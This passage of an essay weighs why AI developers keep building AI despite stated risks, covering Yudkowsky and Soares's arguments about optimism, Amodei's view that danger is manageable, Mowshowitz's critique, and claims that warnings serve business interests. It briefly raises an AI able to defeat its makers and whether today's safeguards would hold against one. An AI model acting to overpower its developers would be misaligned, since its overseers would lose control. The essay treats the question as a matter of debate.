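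Yudkowsky and Soares also blame optimism. They imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge but sees at most a 20% chance of obstacles. Company founders tend to overrate their chances, and the people who took the danger most seriously did not found AI companies. So the industry's leaders, like test pilots, are partly selected for their willingness to accept the risk.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many developers do not feel what they say they believe. Before OpenAI existed, Altman remarked that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies". Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that someone picturing his own death and his friends' deaths would talk like that, though they admit they are guessing. A joke is also weak evidence of what someone feels, as Fermi's bets before the Trinity test showed.

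Amodei's writing supports a simpler explanation, that developers continue because they judge the danger manageable. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully people train, test and restrain their models, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and that the right choices can make it "very small". His 25% estimate is compatible with this if most of that danger comes from mistakes developers could still avoid. A developer who believed the risk could be reduced this way could feel the danger fully and still keep building AI.

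Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that Amodei has to believe it because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice. They disagree about whether the same methods will work on an AI that could defeat its makers. Success with weaker models cannot settle that, just as Rush's successful dives did not show that his submersible was safe.

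Others think the warnings mainly serve business interests. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic, and Trent calls existential risk the company's marketing department. Rules that bind every developer may well favor the leading firm. But Amodei was already talking about a 10 or 20% risk in 2023, when Anthropic was far smaller, and commercial advantage cannot explain why Coxon gave up his career.

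The events of 2026 do not clearly favour any of these explanations. Amodei changed his mind after a real warning, which is evidence against the idea that he never took the danger seriously. But people who were used to the danger, or who thought it manageable, might also have waited two weeks. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, and Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage. Amodei has promised to stop if he loses confidence that anyone can build AI safely, but the company would have to give up far more to do that.
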